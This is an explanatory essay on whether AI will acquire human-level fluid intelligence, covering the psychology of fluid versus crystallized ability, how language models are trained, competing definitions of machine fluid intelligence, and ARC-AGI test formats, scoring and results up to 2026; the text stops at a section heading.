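# Will AI acquire human-level fluid intelligence, and will it come from new algorithms or emerge from scale?

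## The question and the background it needs

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and learn new skills from little experience. Psychologists contrast it with crystallized intelligence, which is stored knowledge and practised skill applied to familiar kinds of problems. A doctor draws mostly on crystallized intelligence to recognise measles at a glance, but also needs a good deal of fluid intelligence when facing the first patients with an unknown disease.

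Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, hold more knowledge than any person, but researchers disagree about how well they handle problems unlike any in their training. Will AI come to handle unfamiliar problems as well as people do, and if so, how? Larger models and longer training might be enough, or someone might first have to invent a different way for machines to learn. The answer affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, because some of those tasks, especially scientific research, keep producing problems that nobody has seen before.

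### Fluid and crystallized intelligence in people

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" ability in a 1943 paper on measuring adult intelligence, and published an experimental test of the theory in 1963. He described fluid ability as a general power to perceive relations, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines, and crystallized ability as habits of judgement in a particular field. Fluid ability builds these habits, which then work without fresh insight. In a 1941 letter, which Brown (2016) quotes in *Hebb and Cattell*, Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living coral once reached.

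Much of the idea came from Donald Hebb, a psychologist who tested patients after brain surgery. One man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe scored well above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles, so a single intelligence score would have hidden the operation's effect. Brown concludes from Hebb's and Cattell's letters that Cattell took over Hebb's distinction and renamed it, though Cattell later maintained that they had reached it independently. Hebb contrasted the capacity to develop new patterns of response with the functioning of patterns already developed, and he warned against reading this as a contrast between intelligence and knowledge. For example, a chess player's learned ability to spot an attack is crystallized, even though it isn't a fact that anyone could look up.

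Fluid intelligence tests often use matrix puzzles of the kind that John Raven devised in the 1930s. In a simple three-by-three example, the top row has a white circle, a white square and a white triangle. The middle row has a grey square, a grey triangle and a grey circle. The bottom row has a black triangle, a black circle and an empty cell to fill in. The answer is a black square, because each row has a single colour and contains all three shapes. Test-takers can work out those two rules without any schooling. In a test of crystallized intelligence, they might have to choose the word closest in meaning to "frugal" from thrifty, fragile, cheerful and hungry. Someone who doesn't know the word cannot reason their way to the answer.

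Many problems allow both approaches. John Horn, Cattell's student and later collaborator, gave an example in 1969. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A teenager who knows algebra writes x for the number of one-legged patients, adds up x + ½(100 − x) × 2, and gets 100. A younger child might notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, like the one-legged ones, and reach 100 without algebra. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which approach produced it, and the same problem arises whenever people test machines.

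Horn also added more broad abilities to Cattell's pair, and the resulting Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory underlies many of today's IQ tests. His 1966 study with Cattell used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Schneider (2025), in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, applied modern versions of the method to the same data from 297 people. With only two factors, the split between fluid and crystallized ability reappeared. But the data supported four factors, perhaps five, with visual ability separate from fluid reasoning and speed in its own group.

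Fluid and crystallized ability both grow during childhood, but from early adulthood fluid ability falls while crystallized ability holds steady or rises, according to Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*. They caution that part of the apparent decline may be a loss of speed, because most fluid tests have a time limit. They also report that critics doubt how much the distinction adds when ranking people, because fluid scores almost coincide with the general factor that runs through all mental tests.

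### Why the two go together in people and need not in machines

People who do well on matrix puzzles also tend to have large vocabularies. Cattell's explanation, investment theory, is that children use their fluid ability to acquire knowledge, so a child with more fluid ability learns more from the same lesson and the differences accumulate. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* cites work suggesting that children from richer homes, who get more chances to learn, can use more of their fluid ability to acquire knowledge.

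Studies that follow the same people over time give the theory mixed support. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, and found that initial fluid ability did not significantly predict gains in crystallized ability. One year is a short time for knowledge to accumulate, but other studies have also found no effect, and some have found the reverse pattern. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* presents a rival account, mutualism, in which each ability helps the other grow. For instance, a larger vocabulary might make it easier to break down reasoning problems, and better reasoning might make it easier to learn new words.

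Both accounts describe learners with one lifetime and a modest supply of lessons and books. Language models learn from far more text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models in unusual detail. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its first stage of training, and four smaller ones were trained on about 22 trillion each. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 86,000 years of nonstop reading to get through 15.1 trillion tokens. Someone who reads for two hours a day over sixty years reads about 660 million words, roughly 1/17,000 of the text used in the largest model's first stage.

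The comparison is rough, since AI systems wrote a large share of that text and people learn from much besides reading. Still, it shows how weak the link between the two abilities can be. A machine that learned only a thousandth as much from each page as a person does would still end up with about seventeen times as much knowledge. A person who knows a great deal of law probably learns quickly, because nobody has time to learn that much slowly. The same knowledge in a machine does not show whether it learns well or badly, so fluid ability in machines has to be tested separately.

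Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns that human experience does not prepare people for. AI researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", meaning that a system is very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder.

### How developers make a language model

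Developers of capable models rarely release their data or explain their decisions, so the clearest accounts of training come from open projects such as K2-Horizon. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or small piece of text, in a very large body of text. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training software then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. It does this by reducing the average of a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

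Pretraining uses most of the computing power and supplies most of the model's knowledge. K2-Horizon's developers then continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work. After these stages, a model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers.

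The next stage is RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), which rewards a model for correct answers in areas such as mathematics and code, where a computer can check them automatically. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides the work between a generator, which produces attempts, and a trainer, which updates the model on them. Suppose the generator writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the correct answer. Each correct solution scores 1 and each wrong one 0, for an average of 0.25. In a common form of the method, the trainer subtracts this average from each score, leaving +0.75 for the correct solutions and −0.25 for the wrong ones. It then makes the steps in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If all eight solutions are correct, every difference is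 zero and the model learns nothing, so the developers of Olmo 3, another open family of models, discarded problems that their model already solved too often.

The checking can extend beyond math and code. For the largest K2-Horizon model, developers trained five versions, one each for search, office work, using software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, which included declining to answer when appropriate. Each version interacted with an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated customer, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers then merged the weights of all five versions into one model.

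These later stages can be short. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of its larger reasoning model took about 56 days to make. Pretraining and its extensions took roughly 47 of those days, and everything afterwards, including RLVR, took about nine.

### What happens when people use the model

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but it can still learn a task from the material in its prompt. This is called in-context learning. If a prompt states that "dax 3" gives 7 and "dax 5" gives 11, and then asks for "dax 10", a capable model can infer a rule (double the number and add one) and answer 21, even though the made-up word had no such meaning in the training data. The rule applies only within that conversation and is not carried over to later ones.

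Models can also reason at length before they answer. A model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so it can use its written reasoning as a scratchpad. It can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again. Ettinger and colleagues made one version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning first and another that answers directly to save time on everyday requests. Reasoning first uses more computing power on a question but adds nothing to the model's stored knowledge.

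A model by itself only produces tokens. To act, it needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. When a model fixes a bug in a program, the harness shows it the relevant files, runs the commands it writes and returns any error messages, perhaps hundreds of times. The essay *Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence* describes today's language models as typically reset between sessions. Notes saved by the harness can carry information into the next session, but they only partly make up for the reset, because the model has to reread them each time.

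### Three possible answers

One answer is that human-level fluid intelligence will emerge from current methods. An ability emerges when it appears as models, data or training grow, without anyone having designed it in. On this view, a model that learns to predict enough varied text, and then practises on enough varied problems, has to acquire general ways of learning and reasoning because memorised answers no longer suffice. In-context learning and long reasoning would then be early forms of fluid intelligence, and developers would mainly need to extend what they already do.

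Others think that no amount of computing power or data will be enough, and that progress depends on algorithmic innovation, a change in how a system is built or how it learns. One example would be a system that updates its weights as it works, so that it retains what it learns from each new problem. How long such innovation takes depends on how many ideas are missing and how hard they are to find. It might take a few years if only one simple idea is missing, but could take decades if a series of deep ones is needed.

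The third answer is that AI could transform the world without human-level fluid intelligence. Most paid work consists largely of applying known methods to familiar kinds of problem, and a machine with enormous knowledge and practised skill might do nearly all of it. *Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence* makes the related argument that AI systems could bring about a transformation by repeatedly turning their discoveries into stored knowledge, without strongly superhuman fluid intelligence. This answer is compatible with either of the other two, because machines with modest fluid intelligence might take over most of the economy first and reach the human level later, through further scaling or through new algorithms they helped to find.

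## What fluid intelligence means for a machine

Psychologists can usually assume that the people they test with matrix puzzles haven't spent years practising them. They can't assume this about a machine, because its developers may have trained it on a million similar puzzles or written rules for solving them into its code. A definition of fluid intelligence for machines therefore has to specify details that psychologists could leave vague, such as how much practice to allow and whether a slow learner that ends up very good deserves more or less credit than a fast one.

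### Skill gained from little experience

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, put his definition in mathematical form. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, equates intelligence with the efficiency of acquiring new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Each term is an amount of information, relative to the size of the solution. Suppose the shortest computer program that performs a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

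Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. If 200 of the 1,000 bits follow from what is built in, priors are 0.2. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts.

Experience is the relevant new information that a system receives while it practises. If practice supplies 300 bits, experience is 0.3 for a learner that absorbs them the first time, and repetition adds nothing. If a learner absorbs them only on the fourth showing, experience is 1.2, because the information counts as new each time.

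Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that neither starting knowledge nor practice supplies. Here it is the remaining 500 bits, a difficulty of 0.5. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. During practice, a learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have passed. When the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, and success shows no intelligence in Chollet's sense.

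The quick learner in this example scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the learner that needed four showings scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.2) ≈ 0.36. Chollet's full formula also weights each task by its value and by the level of skill required, and it lowers the score of a system that reaches that level only some of the time.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. The formula works better as a guide to designing tests, and Chollet based the ARC puzzles on it. The formula also separates the learner from what it produces. In his terms, the training procedure is what might be intelligent, and a finished chess program is only its output, as a written proof is a mathematician's output.

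A language model's priors are hard to measure. A model trained on a thousand explanations of a type of puzzle starts with much of the solution, but outsiders who cannot search the training data cannot tell how much. Chollet proposes using only puzzles that rely on knowledge people have at birth or soon after (that objects persist and agents have goals, plus small numbers and basic geometry), and hiding the test puzzles from both the system and its developers.

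Critics more readily accept that efficient learning is related to intelligence than that the two are the same. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, raises a more practical concern, about the tests rather than the definition, that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

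### Scores on the abilities that psychologists test

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the tests psychologists give people. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, each worth 10 points out of 100. The closest to fluid intelligence is on-the-spot reasoning, which they describe as solving new problems that learned habits and scripts alone cannot handle. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also classes this ability as fluid.

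Of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, four are for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), one for planning and one for adaptation. In one theory-of-mind question, a shopper carries a closed can of mouldy crisps to the till, and the test-taker must judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. A card-sorting test measures adaptation: the test-taker has to find an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt.

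GPT-4 (2023) scored 0 out of 10 on this ability, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 7. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. Across all abilities, GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores are now more useful for showing what the method measures than for judging current AI.

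Chollet treats learning from feedback as nearly the whole of intelligence, but here it is worth only one point, under on-the-spot reasoning. Lasting learning is scored separately, as long-term memory storage, and both models scored zero on it. The score also doesn't depend on how much practice a system has had. Hendrycks and colleagues tell evaluators to rephrase questions, or to use similar but distinct ones, in case a developer has trained on the test. This catches a model that memorised particular answers, but a model that practised the same kind of puzzle a million times would still get full credit.

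### What thinking adds

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2025 essay *Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence* defines crystallized intelligence as the performance a system reaches with very little computation, such as a single pass through a neural network. It defines fluid intelligence as the improvement over that level when the system uses all the computation available to it.

His example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Its policy network, trained at first on expert games, immediately proposes good moves. Monte Carlo tree search then explores how the game might continue after each one. The network's strength on its own is crystallized intelligence, and the extra strength from the search is fluid intelligence. AlphaGo also turned fluid intelligence into crystallized intelligence. It played against itself using the search, and training on those games improved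 the network until it could immediately propose moves that had once required a long search.

This definition has the advantage that anyone can apply it by running a system with and without time to think. But it gives odd results when a system improves. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems instantly and 75% after reasoning, so its fluid part is 45 points. After more training, it solves 70% instantly and still 75% after reasoning. Its fluid part has shrunk to 5 points, even though it can do everything it could before. The definition also counts long but familiar procedures as fluid. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes many steps, and almost nobody gets the answer at a glance, so all of the performance would count as fluid, though a psychologist would call it practised skill.

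### Minutes and months

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, divides fluid intelligence into a short-run kind and a long-run kind. He calls the short-run kind "adaptation" and suggests that the long-run kind may amount to sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A lawyer who joins a new firm uses the short-run kind to make sense of an unfamiliar contract within an hour, and the long-run kind to learn over six months what the firm's clients care about and which of her colleagues' habits to copy. Greenblatt thinks current AI systems are relatively stronger at the short-run kind.

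The split fits language models well because in-context learning is only short-term. Anything a model learns over months has to be stored in notes or added to its weights through further training.

Long-run learning is less clearly a separate ability. Developers have mostly trained models on tasks much shorter than a month, so models may be weak at long tasks only because they lack practice. Those who consider it a separate ability reply that a person who had done only varied school projects of up to eight hours would struggle at first with a year-long project, but would probably manage it. Others doubt this, because students who do research well have usually completed a few projects of similar length. Both sides accept that people need only a handful of examples. That is a claim about sample efficiency, so most of the long-run gap between people and machines remains whichever side is right.

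### Results per unit of input

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, uses "fluid" and "crystallized" because other people do, but thinks the distinction is neither very clear nor very useful. He prefers to talk about general intelligence, which he describes roughly as cross-domain optimization power divided by inputs, an idea he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Optimization power is the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high among all possible outcomes. If only one plan in a million would work as well as the one a system found, the system has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits. "Cross-domain" means that the system can do this in many fields, and the inputs are the resources it uses to do it.

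Like Chollet's formula, this is a ratio with resources in the denominator. Chollet counts only information, though he mentions that others might use computing power, time, energy or risk instead. Benson-Tilsen's inputs could include any of these, which makes his version broader and much harder to apply. Still, his doubt about the usual distinction has some force. He thinks the most important part of technical thinking is orienting oneself in a new field in a way that leads to real understanding in the long run. A system might do very well on matrix puzzles without being able to do that.

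### Four hard cases

A table that listed a good answer to every question anyone could ask would score zero by Chollet's formula, because it would contain the whole solution from the start and have nothing left to generalize. It would also have no fluid intelligence on Cotton-Barratt's account, because time to think would not improve its answers. It would have neither of Greenblatt's two kinds, because it would neither adapt nor learn. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues would give it full marks for reasoning, even if the questions were rephrased, because the table would contain the rephrasings too. Benson-Tilsen's ratio would be tiny if the inputs included the work of compiling the table, and enormous if they included only the work of looking up answers.

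No such table can exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if only a minute share of those strings are sensible questions, a system that answers them well must derive most answers from something far more compact than a list. A broad and unpredictable test therefore rules out pure lookup, but not the more modest table that Chollet describes, which stores the situations met in practice and copies the response from the most similar one. He argues that with unlimited practice data this would be enough to master any video game, though the table would handle only situations close to those it had stored. In 2019 he thought deep learning systems worked this way. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of the public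 being able to play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a subtler version of the same charge against language models. If a prompt sets a made-up variable to −1 and asks for 3 plus that variable, a model answers 2, even though the variable's name is new to it. According to the essay, the model has only filled a slot in a stored module for arithmetic, and all its apparent learning works this way, with increasingly abstract modules. Fluid intelligence would mean building new modules, which the essay says language models do not do. On this view, general intelligence is all or nothing. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* instead describes a sliding scale, from shallow rules that work in a few situations to deep models of the world that support the invention of new tools and concepts.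 The sliding scale is easier to work with, because modules that are abstract enough and combine freely enough would produce behaviour indistinguishable from building new ones. The all-or-nothing essay itself concedes that outsiders would find it very hard to detect general intelligence below the superhuman level.

The definitions disagree most about AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. It started from the rules of Go, chess or shogi and became superhuman by playing tens of millions of games against itself. It scores low on Chollet's formula because it needed so much experience. On Cotton-Barratt's measure it has a substantial fluid component, because it plays much better with search than its network does alone. It could hardly attempt the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and its optimization power is confined to board games. Its long-run sample efficiency is far below that of a person, who improves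 much more over a thousand games.

The number of games AlphaZero played shows how one system learned, but it is weaker evidence about how efficiently machines could learn if designers made that the goal. Self-play games are easy to generate, so AlphaZero's designers had little reason to limit them. Its network was also far smaller than a language model, let alone a brain, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data.

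In a third case, training gives a system good habits of exploration. Russo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, trained a model to choose which observation to make next and to guess the hidden answer from the results. For example, it might have to find the best of several options by sampling them. On new tasks, it gathered evidence and inferred the answer with no change to its weights, and it performed about as well as methods designed for such problems. A commenter on *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* calls habits like these crystallized, because training put them there. Chollet would disagree, because he treats strategies for learning as intelligence itself and discounts only knowledge about the particular task. He would therefore give the model's habits less credit on tasks from the family it trained on, where they already contain part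 of the solution.

Cotton-Barratt's definition covers exploration poorly because it concerns extra thinking, not extra observations. *You can't skip exploration* builds on his essay to fill this gap, making the search for informative observations central to learning. For forecasting, Chollet's treatment of exploration seems right, because people also owe their curiosity to evolution and childhood, and what matters is how well a habit of exploring works on problems unlike those that produced it.

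The last example is a person with severe amnesia, who reasons normally but forgets each day by the next. A language model without notes is in roughly the same condition, which Hendrycks and colleagues also call "amnesia". On their scale, the person gets all ten points for on-the-spot reasoning and none for memory storage. The person's fluid intelligence is intact by Cotton-Barratt's definition. By Greenblatt's, the short-run kind is intact but the long-run kind is almost gone.

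Under Chollet's formula, a task that takes weeks to learn adds nothing to the amnesiac's score, because the amnesiac never acquires the required skill. But forgetting everything after each task doesn't lower the score, because his basic model clears the learner's memory between tasks for simplicity. In working life, this forgetting would matter a lot. If the same new problem comes up a hundred times, the amnesiac has to solve it every time, while a colleague with a normal memory solves it only once. Weak fluid intelligence therefore does more damage in a system that forgets. Benson-Tilsen's ratio would reflect this, because the amnesiac needs the same inputs again every morning.

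### Two learners, one game

Suppose two learners, Quick and Steady, learn an unfamiliar board game with the same prior knowledge, and an examiner rates their play from 0 to 100. After n games, Quick's score is 70n ÷ (n + 10) and Steady's is 90n ÷ (n + 180). Quick rises fast and levels off just below 70, while Steady climbs slowly towards 90 and overtakes Quick after 585 games.

| Games played | Quick | Steady |
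|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 5 |
| 25 | 50 | 11 |
| 225 | 67 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 88 |

Chollet's formula requires an examiner to choose a skill level. If the level is 50, Quick reaches it in 25 games and Steady in 225. If each game supplies the same amount of relevant information, and both learners start with the same prior knowledge, worth another 25 games, the totals are 50 and 250, and Quick is five times as intelligent at this task. If the level is 80, Steady reaches it after 1,440 games and Quick never does, so only Steady gets a score. Chollet recommends comparing learners only at a level that all of them can reach. This rules out 80, so Quick is rated more intelligent, and the comparison leaves out the higher skill levels that only Steady can reach.

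Greenblatt separates short-run adaptation from long-run sample efficiency. Quick is clearly better at short-run adaptation, with a score of 35 against 5 after ten games. Long-run sample efficiency again depends on the target, since Quick needs less experience to reach modest skill but never reaches great skill, however much experience it gets. A performance test in the style of Hendrycks and colleagues favours whichever learner is ahead when it is given.

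Cotton-Barratt's definition requires Quick's and Steady's scores when they move instantly, which the table doesn't include. Suppose that after 10,000 games, Quick scores 40 when moving instantly and 70 with time to think, while Steady scores 85 and 88. Quick's fluid part is then 30 points and Steady's is 3. Different scores for instant play could reverse that order without changing either learning curve.

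A single game cannot show optimization power across domains, but it can show how much measured efficiency depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose Quick is a person who takes an hour per game and is paid $20 an hour, while Steady is a machine that plays each game for a cent. To reach a score of 50, Quick needs 25 games, which cost $500, and Steady needs 225, which cost $2.25. Quick is therefore nine times as efficient in its use of experience, but Steady is more than two hundred times as efficient in its use of money.

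### What "human-level" could mean

People who say that AI will reach human level may be comparing it with very different groups of people. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed levels of AGI that compare AI with skilled people, as Todd describes in *Do we already have AGI?*. "Competent" AGI outperforms the 50th percentile of that group, "expert" AGI outperforms the 90th, and superintelligent AI outperforms everyone. Todd points out that employers fill most jobs with specialists, so the average person is a poor standard for judging AI at work. Chollet compares AI with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult, but a full score on their scale requires mastery of all ten abilities it measures, which is more than a university degree implies.

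These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same systems. In a *Nature* commentary described in Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that AI is already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They and Hendrycks's group could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AI is generally intelligent.

The length of the task matters as much. A system might match people on problems that take them ten minutes and fall far behind on those that take three months of learning, as one would expect from Greenblatt's split. A claim of human-level fluid intelligence that doesn't specify a task length usually rests on short tests, because longer ones are impractical to run on people.

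A fair comparison must also specify whether the machine may practise only as much as the person does or as much as the same money buys. Equal spending gives machines a large advantage where practice is cheap, as in chess, but little or none where each attempt requires a clinical trial or a year of running a company. Equal experience, in turn, depends on when the counting starts. A model that finds a rule from three examples is level with a person who needs three if only the prompt counts. If pretraining counts too, the model has had far more experience, because it has read thousands of times more text than any person could.

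Greenblatt forecasts when AI will reach the fluid intelligence of top human experts. Someone who shared all his views about how AI is progressing could still give a much earlier date if their standard were the average person with ten minutes to think and the same budget.

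## Results on the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests that compare AI systems with ordinary people on unfamiliar problems, most of which take people 30 seconds to 20 minutes. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 with his 2019 definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Language models did very badly on each test at first and later came close to a full score. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games without instructions.

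These results are the most direct evidence on whether AI has short-run fluid intelligence. How much they prove depends on whether the problems were really unfamiliar to the models and whether the comparison with people is fair.

### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The test-taker works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives three typical rules: complete a pattern, move objects as if gravity pulled them, or remove everything except the largest structure. The made-up puzzle below combines two of these rules. Language models receive the grids as digits. In ARC-AGI's colour code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta, and in this puzzle 0 is an empty cell.

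| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03330 | 00000 | 30000 | 00000 | 66000 |
| 00000 | 00000 | 00660 | 00000 | 00030 |
| 00060 | 00000 | 00660 | 00660 | 00033 |
| 00000 | 03330 | 00000 | 00660 | 00000 |

Both examples fit the rule that the largest shape falls to the bottom and everything else disappears. The first example alone would also fit a rule that green shapes fall and magenta ones vanish, but in the second, the magenta square stays and the green cell vanishes. In the test grid, the green shape has three cells and the magenta bar has two, so the answer is two empty rows followed by 00030 and 00033.

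Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help, and its two or three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but often requires applying several rules, either at once or one after another. One goal listed in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) is to prevent programs from solving the puzzles by brute force, which means trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fits. People take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

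### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), adds exploration. It has 135 games, each on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. A player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions are no advantage. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They judged two games too similar if one program could win both while being half as long as two separate programs.

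In cd82, a public ARC-AGI-3 game, the player presses keys to find out what they do. One key rotates a bucket and another makes it pour or dip paint. The player then has to notice that the bucket's orientation determines which side receives the paint, and that a pattern in the top left corner is a target to copy. After that, the player only has to turn the bucket to match the target, apply the paint, and repeat as needed. The game has six levels, and later levels in ARC-AGI-3 games generally combine what players learned in earlier ones.

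ARC Prize tested the games on nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, eight of the eleven people who tried the game cd82 finished it, and two never got past the second level.

### How ARC Prize scores the games

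A model gets credit for finishing a level and for doing so in few actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the score for each completed level as:

level score = (actions by the median person ÷ actions by the AI)²

If the median person needs 10 actions, a model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The ratio of human to model actions is squared to penalize blind trial and error. Only moves in the game count, so reasoning longer between them doesn't lower a model's score.

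At launch, the scoring compared players with the second-best of about ten people and capped each level at 100%. On April 14, 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation switched to the median person and raised the cap to 115%. Its reasons were that one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard, and that a player who beat the standard on every level but one still couldn't reach 100%. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

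Later levels count more. In a game of five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first to 5 for the last. Suppose the median person needs 10 actions for every level, and a model needs 10, 10, 20 and 40 for the first four and fails the last. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 6.25% and 0, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 27%. A model can therefore finish most of a game and still have a low score. The final result is the average over all games, with each game capped at 100%.

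ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person finishes them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, ARC Prize's figures show that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. The "median person" in the formula is the median among those who finished the level, a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried it.

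In *momom2's Shortform*, an online commenter accuses ARC Prize of choosing its metrics so that people would score 100% and AI less than 1%. The two scores do measure different things, since the human score counts games that somebody solved and the AI score averages efficiency. But the formula alone could not have produced scores below 1%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median person's actions on a level, so a model that finished every level just within this limit would score about 4%. The models that scored below 1% failed to finish most levels.

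### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly for years and then jumped. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that general-purpose models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. That gain came from larger models and more pretraining. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Unlike GPT-3 and GPT-4o, o3 reasoned at length before answering. ARC Prize attributes the jump to this reasoning and reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without it.

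On ARC-AGI-2, o3's score fell to about 3% in April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, while the average person scored 60%. GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9%, at a cost of $1.90 per puzzle according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, ahead of the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. GPT-5.5 reached 0.43% in the spring, and Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. On July 9, Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 7.8%. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On September 2, less than six months after the test's release, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

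### Two scores for the same model

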